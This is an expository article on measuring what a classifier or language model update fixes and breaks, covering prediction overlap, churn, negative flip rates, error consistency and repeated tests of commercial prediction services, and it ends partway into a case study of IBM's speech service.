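# Accuracy gains and changed predictions in model updates: measuring what an update fixes and what it breaks

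## What an accuracy figure leaves out when a model is updated

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "not spam". Other classifiers identify the digit spoken in a recording or the emotion on a face. Most classifiers today learn their task from examples, and nobody can tell from the code how such a program will label an input it has never processed. Developers therefore run it on a *test set*, a collection of inputs whose correct labels people have already decided, and count the right answers. Google's guide for developers defines *accuracy* as the number of correct classifications divided by the total number of classifications. The same measure works for a language model (a program that writes text in reply to text) when its answers can be marked right or wrong.

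Many organisations rent a classifier instead of building one. Their software sends a text or an image to a provider such as Google, Amazon or Microsoft and gets back a label, usually with a confidence score. The provider runs the model on its own machines and can replace it without any change to the customer's code. OpenAI offers a free service that flags harmful text and images, and says in its documentation that it plans to "continuously upgrade" the model behind it. It did so in September 2024. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports a 42% improvement on an internal test in 40 languages, using a summary score for how well the model separates harmful from harmless text. Results improved in 98% of the languages. A customer could not tell from these overall figures how many texts the old model had labelled correctly and the new one mislabels.

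### Five outcomes for one input

Finding out what an update fixes and what it breaks requires running the old and new versions on the same input and comparing both predictions with the correct label. Both versions may be right. The input is a *fixed case* if only the new version is right, and a *broken case* if only the old version is right. If both are wrong, they may give the same wrong label or different ones. An input that gets two different wrong labels is a *changed error*. For example, the old version might label a recording of the word "five" as "nine", and the new version might label it "one". A changed error needs at least three possible labels, because with two there is only one wrong label.

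Here is an invented test of a spam filter on 1,000 emails, before and after an update.

| Outcome | Old version | New version | Prediction | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right under both | right | right | same | 740 |
| Fixed case | wrong | right | changed | 90 |
| Broken case | right | wrong | changed | 60 |
| Wrong under both, same answer | wrong | wrong | same | 110 |
| Changed error | wrong | wrong | changed | 0 (impossible with two labels) |

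The old version gets 740 + 60 = 800 emails right and the new one gets 740 + 90 = 830, so accuracy rises from 80% to 83%. The provider can truthfully announce a gain of three points, or 30 emails. But the update changed the labels of 150 emails, five times as many, and 60 of those labels went from right to wrong. The *net gain* is the 90 emails fixed minus the 60 broken. An update that fixed 30 emails and broke none would produce the same three-point gain, and so would one that fixed 200 and broke 170.

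Making 170 mistakes instead of 200 is an improvement for someone who starts using the filter today, but it may not be one for people who have arranged their work around the old version. They know where it went wrong and have written rules or formed habits to cope, and they have stopped checking the cases it got right. The update's new mistakes fall among those unchecked cases. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, give the example of photo software whose "new and improved" version makes mistakes on old pictures that the previous version had labelled correctly. Each of these mistakes feels like a step backward, even if the average number of errors has gone down.

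Real updates show the pattern in the table. Part of the evidence comes from compressed language models, which are copies shrunk to run more cheaply and often advertised by their makers as equivalent to the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between such copies and their originals, each on one task. In 145 of them the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right, so a net gain of zero is poor evidence that nothing changed.

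Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured full version updates of OpenAI's commercial models. They put 900 test questions to each of three successive models, 50 times per question, so that a single slip would not count as a change. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on a test of instruction following rose by 1.9 points; 11.3% of the prompts got reliably better answers and 8.3% got reliably worse ones. Accuracy on olympiad mathematics rose by much more, 7.3 points, but 6% of the problems still got reliably worse answers. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models' scores could still rise or fall, so these percentages are probably too high for an easier, more ordinary workload. The finding that gains and losses occur together is harder to dismiss, because it held in all nine of their comparisons.

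Losses can also be concentrated in one subject. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared two small open models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from four fields. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points, with gains in economics, law and psychology but a loss in physics. A physics teacher who upgraded because of the overall figure would have ended up with a model that was less accurate in physics.

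### Prediction overlap

The simplest measure of how much an update changed is *prediction overlap* (PO): the share of inputs on which both versions give the same prediction, right or wrong. The name comes from Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *HAPI*, a study of commercial prediction services. Write $D$ for the test set, $|D|$ for the number of cases in it, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, and $f_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{new}}(x)$ for the two predictions. The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false. Then

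$$PO = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{1}\{f_{\text{old}}(x)=f_{\text{new}}(x)\},$$

while the accuracy of the new version is

$$a_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{1}\{f_{\text{new}}(x)=y\}.$$

An overlap of 1 means that no prediction changed, and an overlap of 0 means that every prediction did. In the spam example, the overlap is (740 + 110) / 1,000, or 85%, because it counts the 110 shared mistakes as well as the 740 shared successes. The *changed share* is one minus the overlap, here 15%.

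The formula for overlap, unlike the second formula, does not use the correct label $y$. Overlap can therefore be measured on any set of inputs, including ones that no person has labelled, but it does not show whether the changed predictions got better or worse. If two numbers in the table were swapped, so that the update fixed 60 emails and broke 90, accuracy would fall from 83% to 80% and overlap would still be 85%. Someone who has only the two columns of predictions cannot tell which update is better.

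With only two labels, every changed prediction is either a fix or a new error, and the overlap between the old and new predictions, together with both accuracy figures, is enough to calculate how many there are of each. With more labels, those figures are no longer enough. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), a study of how the presentation of a question shifts a language model's answer, points out that an answer can change from one wrong choice to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. The share of answers that change, the share that change for the worse and the net change in accuracy are then separate quantities, and a low overlap may be partly due to these changes between wrong answers.

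Overlap also doesn't measure changes in the confidence score that comes with a label. Chen and colleagues describe a customer who trusts any prediction with a score above 90% and sends the rest to a human expert. If an update lowers some scores below that threshold without changing any labels, the overlap is 100%, but the expert gets more work. OpenAI similarly warns users of its moderation service that policies that rely on its scores may need recalibration as the model changes.

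### Where the terms come from

The older word for the share of predictions that change is "churn". *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as a measure for comparing two classifiers. The researchers, most of them at Google, were addressing the problem of a team that launches one improved classifier after another. They called changes for the better wins and changes for the worse losses, and they called wins and losses that cancel out "unnecessary churn". Such changes disorient users and disrupt other software that depends on the predictions. They also make it harder to establish statistically that the new classifier is better. In the paper's example, an update raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. At best, the new classifier keeps every right answer and corrects errors on 1% of the cases, for a churn of 1%. At worst, it corrects all of the old errors, 10%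 of the cases, and makes new ones on another 9%, for a churn of 19%.

Yan and colleagues, at Amazon, focused only on the cases an update breaks. They called a broken case a "negative flip" and a fixed case a "positive flip", and defined the *negative flip rate* as negative flips divided by all test cases (60 out of 1,000, or 6%, in the spam example). They grouped together all cases that both versions get wrong, so their scheme does not record when one wrong answer changes to another. They worked with image classifiers and found that even a very large improvement does not bring the rate to zero. Replacing AlexNet, an early image network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still broke about 3% of the cases.

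In both papers, the researchers could train the new model themselves, and much of their work went into training methods that keep it close to the old one. Chen and colleagues studied commercial services from the outside, as customers. They sent the same inputs to the services between 2020 and 2022, recorded the outputs, and reported that the share of changed predictions was often larger than the change in accuracy.

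Later authors use terms inconsistently, which makes published numbers harder to compare. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) uses "churn" as in 2016, for every changed prediction. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) uses "predictive churn" for broken cases only. Singh counts items that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Cacioli counts only items whose change is too large to be due to chance in repeated sampling.

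Papers also differ in the denominator they use. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides negative flips by the number of cases the old version got right. In the spam example, this gives 60 out of 800, or 7.5%, while the original definition, which divides by all cases, gives 6%. Both rates are valid, but the 6% is more useful for judging how much of the total traffic got worse, and the 7.5% for judging how far to keep trusting what used to work.

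### Who needs the comparison

Developers who build on a provider's model need to know what an update breaks more often than others do, because they rarely control when it happens. Providers retire old models on a schedule, and a customer must then move to a successor or lose access. A customer who accepts any successor with a higher score will miss the cases it breaks. In six of Xu and Wu's comparisons, the average improved but between 4.4% and 8.3% of the items became reliably worse. What counts as broken also depends on the customer. On the instruction-following test, the score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking forgave small departures from the required format. The full drop affects a program that parses the replies automatically, while a person reading them might not notice any difference.

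Auditors have a related problem because the model they tested may no longer exist. New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of the AI tools they use in hiring, and a result can serve as evidence for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether such a result stays accurate. Language models from several providers decided how much to invest in a startup, and only the founder's name and university varied. A year later, providers had retired two of the four models tested in September 2025 and withdrawn a third from the channel that the audit used. The fourth, still available under the same name, continued to favour founders from elite universities, but the extra amount it invested in them had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size, so the audit's figure was out of date.

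Researchers have difficulty reproducing results once the model behind them is gone. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language processing and found that 20,575 of them used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which outsiders can reach only through the company. Of these, 71.6% relied on at least one version that the provider has since marked for retirement, and about a third on one that it has already shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models named an exact version. A researcher who repeats such an experiment on a successor model and gets a different result has to work out whether the original finding was wrong or the change of model caused the difference.

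Then there are the people about whom the model makes a prediction, who usually never hear of the update. Watson-Daniels and colleagues mention the loan applicant whom the old model would have approved and the new one turns down, although the new one is more accurate on average. (Whether that refusal is a broken case or a fixed one depends on whether the applicant would have repaid, which a lender that refuses the loan will not find out.)

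*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 78,475 emergency visits to simulate an update to a model that ranks patients by their risk of needing admission. The update added laboratory results, which only some patients have three hours after arrival. Overall, an alert list of the top 20% then caught more of the patients who went on to be admitted. But among admitted patients without laboratory results, it caught only 4.2%, while the list from a model retrained on the old inputs alone caught 18.8%. Data from a second hospital showed almost the same drop. A hospital would have to look at patients without laboratory results separately to notice the drop. Setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without results, a simple change, recovered most or all of the loss.

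## Calculating fixed and broken shares from accuracy and overlap

Suppose a customer has run both versions of a classifier on the same test set but kept only the old accuracy, the new accuracy and the prediction overlap. The customer can use these figures to calculate exactly how many cases the update fixed and broke if there are only two possible labels, but with more labels can calculate only a range, which can be wide.

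### The two equations

Here $a$ is the old accuracy and $a'$ is the new one, $f$ (without a subscript) is the fixed share, $b$ is the broken share, and $s$ is the share of changed errors. The share of cases that both versions get right is $r$, and the share where both give the same wrong answer is $w$. All of these are fractions of the whole test set. Every case is either fixed, broken, a changed error, right in both versions, or the same error in both, so $f + b + s + r + w = 1$.

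The old version's right answers are the cases that both versions get right plus the broken cases. For the new version, the fixed cases take the place of the broken ones:

$$a = r + b, \qquad a' = r + f.$$

Subtracting the old accuracy from the new one removes $r$ and leaves the net gain:

$$\Delta = a' - a = f - b.$$

The two versions give the same answer on the cases in $r$ and $w$, so $PO = r + w$. The other three outcomes make up the changed share:

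$$1 - PO = f + b + s.$$

The net accuracy gain is the fixed share minus the broken share, but the changed share counts both, so it can never be smaller than the change in accuracy. If someone reports an accuracy gain of five points and a changed share of 3%, either there is a mistake or the two figures come from different inputs.

The most informative quantity is the excess of the changed share over the accuracy change:

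$$1 - PO - |\Delta| = 2\min(f, b) + s.$$

This holds because $f + b$ is the larger share plus the smaller, while $|\Delta|$ is the larger minus the smaller, so subtracting $|\Delta|$ from $f + b$ leaves twice the smaller share. When accuracy rises, the smaller share is $b$, and the excess is $2b + s$. Each broken case counts twice because one extra fixed case offsets it, and the pair leaves accuracy unchanged. An excess of zero after a rise in accuracy means that the update broke nothing.

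### An exact answer with two labels

With two labels there are no changed errors, so $s = 0$. Replacing $f$ with $b + \Delta$ in the equation for the changed share gives $1 - PO = 2b + \Delta$, and hence

$$b = \frac{1 - PO - \Delta}{2}, \qquad f = \frac{1 - PO + \Delta}{2}.$$

In the spam example, accuracy rose by 3 points and 15% of the labels changed. The broken share is (15 − 3) / 2 = 6%, and the fixed share is (15 + 3) / 2 = 9%. Cormier and colleagues also worked with two labels. They rewrote churn as the average absolute difference between the two versions' errors, where a wrong label counts as 1 and a right one as 0.

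All four updates below raise accuracy from 80% to 83% on 1,000 emails.

| Update | Fixed | Broken | Changed | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new mistakes | 30 | 0 | 30 | 97% |
| The spam example | 90 | 60 | 150 | 85% |
| Independent errors | 166 | 136 | 302 | 69.8% |
| As many new mistakes as possible | 200 | 170 | 370 | 63% |

The two versions' errors are independent if knowing whether the old version labelled an email correctly doesn't help predict whether the new version will. The new version then corrects 83% of the old version's 200 mistakes, which is 166, and mislabels 17% of the 800 emails that the old version got right, which is 136. In the worst case, all 170 of the new version's errors fall on emails that the old version labelled correctly. The two accuracies alone are consistent with any number of broken cases from 0 to 170, so calculating the actual number also requires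 the overlap.

The result is only as precise as its inputs. If a provider rounds both accuracies to whole percentages, the net gain can be off by up to one percentage point and the broken share by up to half a point, which is a large error if the true broken share is 1%.

### A range with more labels

With three or more labels, the same substitution leaves an unknown on the right-hand side:

$$b = \frac{1 - PO - \Delta - s}{2}.$$

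There are five unknown shares and only four equations: one for each accuracy, one for the overlap, and the rule that the shares add up to 1. But no share can be negative, and that is enough to confine $b$ to a range:

$$\max(0,\ -\Delta,\ a - PO)\ \le\ b\ \le\ \min\left(a,\ 1 - a',\ \frac{1 - PO - \Delta}{2}\right).$$

The $-\Delta$ on the left matters when accuracy falls, because the update must have broken at least enough cases to account for the fall. The limit $a - PO$ holds because a right answer can only change into a wrong one. If the old version got 800 of 1,000 cases right but only 750 answers stayed the same, at least 50 right answers changed, so the update broke at least 50 cases.

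On the right, an update can't break more cases than the old version had right, $a$, or more than the new version gets wrong, $1 - a'$. Both limits apply even if nobody has measured the overlap. The remaining one is the two-label formula, which becomes a ceiling here because any changed errors push the true value below it. (Once the overlap is known, this ceiling is never higher than $1 - a'$.)

If an update raises the accuracy of a spoken-digit recogniser with ten labels from 80% to 83%, and the overlap is 85%, the broken share lies between 0 and 6%. At the lower end, the update fixes 30 cases in 1,000, breaks none, and replaces one wrong digit with another in 120. At the upper end, it fixes 90, breaks 60, and never replaces one wrong digit with another. If the overlap were 75%, the range would be 5% to 11%.

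An update with no broken cases and one with 60 can thus have the same accuracies and overlap, so they can't be told apart from those figures alone. Someone has to compare the predictions with the correct answers case by case, but only where the prediction changed, because those cases include every fixed case, broken case and changed error. Cormier and colleagues describe how practitioners run two classifiers on a billion unlabelled examples and collect those where the predictions differ. Labelling a random sample of these is enough to estimate all three shares. Readers who have only the published scores can't do this, which is one reason why Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, urge researchers to release each model's predictions on individual test items along with its benchmark scores.

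### How common changed errors are

The available measurements suggest that changed errors aren't rare enough for the two-label formula to be a good approximation for every classifier. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared compressed language models with their originals on multiple-choice tests and counted fixed and broken cases together as "flips". Including changed errors would have raised the count by 19% on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the right continuation of a text, by 41% on the science questions of ARC, and by 43% on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. When accuracy barely changes, as in most of their comparisons, the two-label formula overstates the broken share by the same percentages. On MMLU, it would give about 7% for a true broken share of 5%.

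Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied questions that two models both got wrong, using answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 language models and the other with 71. On average, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% on the smaller one. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 13% and 33%. The models therefore chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, but they still often chose different ones.

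Most of those pairs were unrelated models, and an old and a new version of one model should agree more often. Kim and colleagues did find more agreement between models from the same company, and two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases that both got wrong. How much this matters can be calculated. Let $q$ be the share of jointly wrong cases on which the two versions give the same answer. The jointly wrong cases are the new version's errors minus the broken cases, so $s = (1 - q)(1 - a' - b)$, and substituting this into the formula for $b$ gives

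$$b = \frac{1 - PO - \Delta - (1 - q)(1 - a')}{1 + q}.$$

For the spoken digits, with an overlap of 85%, the estimated broken share is 5.8% if $q$ is 97%, 3.3% if $q$ is 60% and 1.5% if $q$ is 42%. Because the estimate varies this much with $q$, it is a poor substitute for checking the changed predictions, unless someone has measured $q$ on the same two versions.

Yan and colleagues report that two ResNet-152 image networks, trained from different random starting points, both had 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the test images. Assuming equal numbers of fixed and broken cases, they put the broken rate at 5.2%. Halving is correct if the 10.4% counts only images that one network got right and the other got wrong. If it also includes images to which the networks gave two different wrong labels, which can easily happen with 1,000 labels, the broken rate is at most 5.2%.

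Researchers disagree about whether changed errors do harm. Dutta and colleagues left them out of their count, partly because users may care less about them, and partly because two free-text answers almost never match word for word, so counting them would inflate the number. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, argue for counting them, because a new kind of mistake disrupts the habits users formed around the old one. Their version of the negative flip rate for multiple-choice tasks includes every case in which the answer changed and the new answer is wrong, which is $b + s$.

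The two positions suit different users. A changed error doesn't matter to a person who reads each answer and discards the bad ones, but it does matter to a program with a rule such as "if the recogniser returns 'nine', ask the speaker to repeat", because the rule no longer catches the mistake once "nine" has become "one". The choice also has a large effect on the numbers. Since $b + s = (1 - PO - \Delta) - b$, the two-label formula gives both the highest possible value of $b$ and the lowest possible value of $b + s$. For the spoken digits at 85% overlap, the broken share is at most 6%, while the rate that Echterhoff and colleagues propose is between 6% and 12%.

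### Four denominators

Researchers divide the number of broken cases by at least four different quantities. Yan and colleagues divide by all test cases in their original rate, and Sheng and Lu divide by the cases the old version got right. The spam example used both. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, divide by the new version's errors and call the result "negative flip impact". Yan and colleagues also use a "relative" rate, dividing by the number of broken cases expected if the two versions' errors were independent.

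The table applies all four to the spam example and to a real pair of models. Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image network, twice on the same images. The two networks had error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%, and treating one as an update of the other gives a broken rate of 6.44%.

| Broken cases as a share of | Formula | Spam example | ResNet-18, trained twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| all cases | $b$ | 6.0% | 6.44% |
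| cases the old version got right | $b/a$ | 7.5% | 9.2% |
| the new version's errors | $b/(1-a')$ | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| broken cases expected if errors were independent | $b/[a(1-a')]$ | 44.1% | 30.5% |

The same result can therefore appear as 6% or as 30%. Three of the four measures have been called some form of "negative flip rate", so a reader has to check the formulas before comparing two papers. The two accuracies are enough to convert one figure into another.

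A broken rate over all cases can't exceed the new version's error rate, so a very accurate model will have a low broken rate even if nearly all of its errors are new. For this reason, Cai and colleagues divided the number of broken cases by the number of errors the new version makes. They worked on parsing, in which a program turns a sentence into a structure, such as a command for a voice assistant. Replacing a parser with one built on a larger language model raised accuracy on whole commands by 1.3 points and broke 3.3% of them. However, 25% of the new parser's errors were on commands that the old parser had handled correctly.

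The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Another update in the same paper replaced a grammar parser with one of a different design. It broke 3.84% of all sentences and 2.14% of all words, so the damage seems greater for sentences. But the broken predictions made up 11% of the new parser's sentence errors and 26% of its word errors. Because one wrong word makes a whole sentence count as wrong, the new parser got about a third of sentences wrong but only about 8% of words, so the broken words were a larger share of its errors.

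*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) recommends reporting two scores together. Backward trust compatibility, $1 - b/a$, is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. Backward error compatibility, $1 - b/(1 - a')$, is the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 95% to 99% and breaks 0.8% of all cases. The trust score is 99.2%, but the error score is only 20%, because 80% of the remaining errors are new. Most workarounds written for the old errors would be out of date, although there would be far fewer errors overall.

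The relative rate helps compare methods of training a new model because it shows whether broken cases fell by more than the general drop in errors would explain. Yan and colleagues tested an existing training method that aligns the two models' internal representations. The broken rate fell from 6.44% to 6.39%, but the new model's error rate also fell, from 30.29% to 29.66%. The relative rate rose from 30.5% to 30.9%, so the method made the new model slightly more accurate without making its errors more like the old model's.

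A relative rate of 100% means that the update broke as many cases as independent errors would. The rate can be higher, as in the spam filter's worst case, where 170 broken cases give a rate of 125%. It stayed below 100% in all of Yan and colleagues' experiments, which they attribute to the models learning from the same data. Independence is therefore a lenient standard for a real update. Training the same small network a second time gives a relative rate of roughly 30%, so a provider who announces that rate for a new version is reporting about what retraining alone can produce.

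### Error consistency

The relative rate covers only broken cases. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced *error consistency*, a measure that treats fixed and broken cases alike. The researchers wanted to know whether image-recognition networks and people find the same pictures difficult. Two accurate observers will both be right on most pictures whether or not they work in the same way, so the measure subtracts the agreement that comes from accuracy alone. It does this by applying Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between two people who sort the same items into categories, to whether each answer was right or wrong.

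The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the share of cases that both versions get right or both get wrong, which is $1 - f - b$. If the errors were independent, the expected agreement would be the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a a' + (1 - a)(1 - a').$$

Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} = 1 - \frac{f + b}{a(1 - a') + (1 - a)a'}.$$

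The form on the right shows how $\kappa$ relates to the relative rate. Its numerator is the number of fixed and broken cases that occurred, and its denominator is the number expected if the two versions' errors were independent. A $\kappa$ of 1 means the two versions are right and wrong on exactly the same cases, 0 means they agree no more than independent versions would, and a negative value means they agree less.

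For the two ResNet-18 networks, the broken share is 6.44% and the fixed share is 6.39%. Together they come to 12.8%, compared with the 42.2% expected if errors were independent, so $\kappa$ is about 0.70. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which a second classifier copies the first one's result with some probability and otherwise responds independently. If both have the same accuracy, $\kappa$ equals the probability of copying. The second ResNet-18 therefore behaves as if it had copied the first one's successes and failures on about 70% of the images.

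This reading fails when the two versions differ in accuracy, as they do in most useful updates. Two such versions can't be right on exactly the same cases, so $\kappa$ can't reach 1. For the four spam-filter updates it is 0.90, 0.50, 0 and −0.23, and the update with 0.90 broke nothing. A larger gain can lower $\kappa$ much further, to 0.29 for an update that raises accuracy from 60% to 90% without breaking any cases. Klein and colleagues prove that if exactly one of the two classifiers is perfect, $\kappa$ is 0 whatever the accuracy of the other, and if both are perfect the formula divides by zero. A buyer who used $\kappa$ as a safety score would reject the best updates. It works better for comparing versions with nearly equal accuracy, such as a model and its compressed copy, provided the test is large enough. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, the margin of uncertainty still spanned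 about 0.2 with 400 cases.

Error consistency also ignores changed errors. Two versions that fail on the same half of a test get a $\kappa$ of 1 even if they never give the same wrong answer. Goel and colleagues corrected this with a measure they call CAPA. In its full form it uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. If only the chosen answers are available, the observed agreement becomes the prediction overlap, and on questions with $k$ options the chance agreement becomes

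$$c_{\text{exp}} = a a' + \frac{(1 - a)(1 - a')}{k - 1},$$

because two independent wrong answers, spread evenly over the $k - 1$ wrong options, coincide once in $k - 1$ times. With two options this is the same as error consistency. With four options, accuracies of 80% and 83% and an overlap of 85%, CAPA is 0.54. It is the better measure of how alike two versions are, but it uses the same three summary figures as the bounds on $b$ and can't separate fixed cases from broken ones either.

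### Lucky guesses

None of these measures corrects for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. A model that can't answer a question may still pick the right option by chance. If it picks a wrong option after an update, the case counts as broken, although the model is no less able to answer the question than before.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, a study of post-training, the later stages of training that turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. Like Yan and colleagues, they count cases that go from right to wrong as a share of all cases, and call this share "forgetting". They argue that averages are inadequate because remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

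Their correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. A random pick is wrong $k - 1$ times for every time it is right, so a model that gets a share $1 - a$ of the questions wrong must have got another $(1 - a)/(k - 1)$ right by luck. If the two versions' guesses are independent, the new version will miss a share $1 - a'$ of those lucky cases. Luck alone then breaks

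$$\frac{(1 - a)(1 - a')}{k - 1}$$

of all cases, and Harmon and colleagues subtract this from the broken share, stopping at zero. Luck fixes the same share as it breaks, so subtracting it from both leaves the net gain as it was. With four options and accuracies of 80% and 83%, the correction is 1.1 points, and a broken share of 6% becomes 4.9%.

That may well be too little, because the questions that the new version can't answer are likely to be ones that the old version couldn't answer either. Under the same assumption of random picks, the new version guesses on 22.7% of the questions. If the old version had guessed on all of those too, it would have been right on a quarter of them, and the new version would miss three quarters of that quarter. Guessing alone would then break about 4% of all cases, or more than two thirds of the 6%. The clustering of wrong answers that Kim and colleagues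 found would lower this figure, because a case doesn't change when the model picks the same tempting option before and after an update.

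## What repeated tests of commercial services found

Outsiders can learn how a commercial classifier has changed by sending it the same inputs on different dates and comparing its answers. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) did this for three tasks: judging whether a review is positive or negative, naming the emotion on a face, and recognising a spoken digit or command. For each task, they tested three services on four public datasets, making 36 pairs of service and dataset in total. The services came from companies including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. They ran every pair in spring 2020 and again in spring 2021. The inputs and correct labels stayed the same, so any change in accuracy had to come from the services.

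Accuracy changed by more than one point in 12 of the 36 pairs. Most of these changes were between one and three points, but Google's speech service gained more than 20 points on DIGIT, a set of 2,000 recordings of spoken digits. IBM's speech service lost 7 points on AMNIST, a larger set of spoken digits, partly because it had begun to transcribe "four" as "five". Amazon's sentiment service improved on three sets of reviews and got worse on a fourth. The other 24 pairs may still include updates that fixed many cases and broke about as many.

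Chen, Cai and colleagues therefore recommended comparing *confusion matrices*. A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each correct label and a column for each predicted label, and each cell gives the share of inputs with that pair of labels. Comparing the matrices from before and after an update splits the net gain by correct label, which can reveal broken cases that don't show in the total. On YELP, a set of 20,000 customer reviews, Amazon's update brought a net gain on negative reviews equal to 2.7% of the whole set and a net loss on positive ones equal to 0.6%. These are net figures, so the update fixed the predictions for at least 540 reviews and broke those for at least 120.

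The same reasoning applies to IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews, on which the service lost 1.1 points overall but 5 points on positive reviews. If the 5 points are a share of all reviews, like the cells of the matrix, the update broke at least 5% of the predictions and fixed at least 3.9%. If they are a share of only the positive reviews, which make up half the set, the minimums are 2.5% and 1.4%. The true numbers can be higher because fixed and broken cases within one class cancel out.

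### HAPI

The survey grew into HAPI, the dataset that the term "prediction overlap" comes from. Chen and colleagues collected 1,761,417 records between 2020 and 2022, each with an input, a service's prediction and its confidence score. They repeated the tests of the first three tasks in spring 2022 and added three more tasks: listing the objects in a photo, reading the text in a photo, and finding the names of people, places and organisations in a document. They tested the services for the new tasks in autumn 2020 and early 2022. HAPI covers 63 pairs of service and dataset, and performance changed in more than 60% of them.

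For the three original tasks, Chen and colleagues reported overlap averaged over three comparisons (2020 with 2021, 2020 with 2022, and 2021 with 2022). Among the speech services, it ranged from 75.6% (IBM on DIGIT) to 99.1% (Google on a set of household commands). All three speech services changed substantially, but only one of the three sentiment services (Amazon's) and one of the three emotion services (Microsoft's) did. The sentiment service of the Chinese company Baidu had an overlap of 100%, which does not mean it was good. It classified only 51.6% of the English film reviews correctly in every year, barely better than chance.

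The added tasks showed larger changes. The accuracy of Everypixel, a photo-tagging service, fell from 47% to 27% on a large image collection, with an overlap below 30%. Google's text reader changed its output for more than 80% of the images in two datasets within six months in 2022, while its accuracy on one of them rose by 4 points. These outputs are lists or strings and can be partly right, so Chen and colleagues scored each one by dividing the number of labels it shared with the correct list by the number of distinct labels across both lists. Counting fixed and broken cases would first require a rule for how much of a list has to be right.

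### Amazon's sentiment service: two labels

About 10% of Amazon's predictions on IMDB changed while its accuracy moved by about one point. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign of a general pattern, in which updates fix some errors and make new ones. Because the reviews have only two labels, the formula from the previous section gives the shares of predictions that were fixed and broken. Accuracy was 79.1% in 2020, 78.0% in 2021 and 78.1% in 2022, so the average net gain over the three pairs of years is −0.67 points. The average overlap of 88.6% gives a changed share of 11.4%. The average broken share is then (11.4 + 0.67) / 2, or 6.0%, and the average fixed share is 5.4%. The formula can be applied to averages because it only adds, subtracts and halves. The same calculation is possible for the other three sets of reviews.

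| Reviews | Accuracy in 2020, 2021 and 2022 | Average overlap | Average broken share | Average fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (English, films) | 79.1%, 78.0%, 78.1% | 88.6% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| YELP (English, businesses) | 86.9%, 88.9%, 88.9% | 95.7% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| WAIMAI (Chinese, food delivery) | 82.4%, 84.9%, 84.9% | 94.2% | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| SHOP (Chinese, online shopping) | 89.0%, 90.5%, 90.5% | 95.9% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

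These averages probably understate how much the predictions changed for a customer. On three of the four sets, accuracy was identical in 2021 and 2022, which suggests that Amazon made one large update before the second test and changed little or nothing after it. A comparison in which nothing changed lowers the average. If almost none of the IMDB predictions changed after 2021, about 17% must have changed in each of the other two comparisons, and the update broke the predictions for about 9% of the reviews and fixed them for about 8%.

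The broken and fixed shares in the table are based on the assumption that there were only two labels. Chen and colleagues call the task binary and matched each service's labels to a common list by hand, but they don't explain what they did with answers such as "neutral", which some sentiment services also return. If they kept such answers as a third label, some of the changes could be changed errors, from one wrong label to another, and the shares would be upper limits. Either way, the update must have fixed some reviews and broken others on IMDB and YELP, because the gains and losses by class in the 2021 survey don't depend on the number of labels.

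### IBM's speech service: ten labels

In Chen and colleagues' case study on DIGIT, the accuracy of IBM's service rose from 74.7% in 2020 to 78.0% in 2021 (their text gives the gain as 4 points), and 20.6% of its predictions changed. They suggest that the update may have fixed some mistakes but also made the service get some recordings wrong that it had previously got right.

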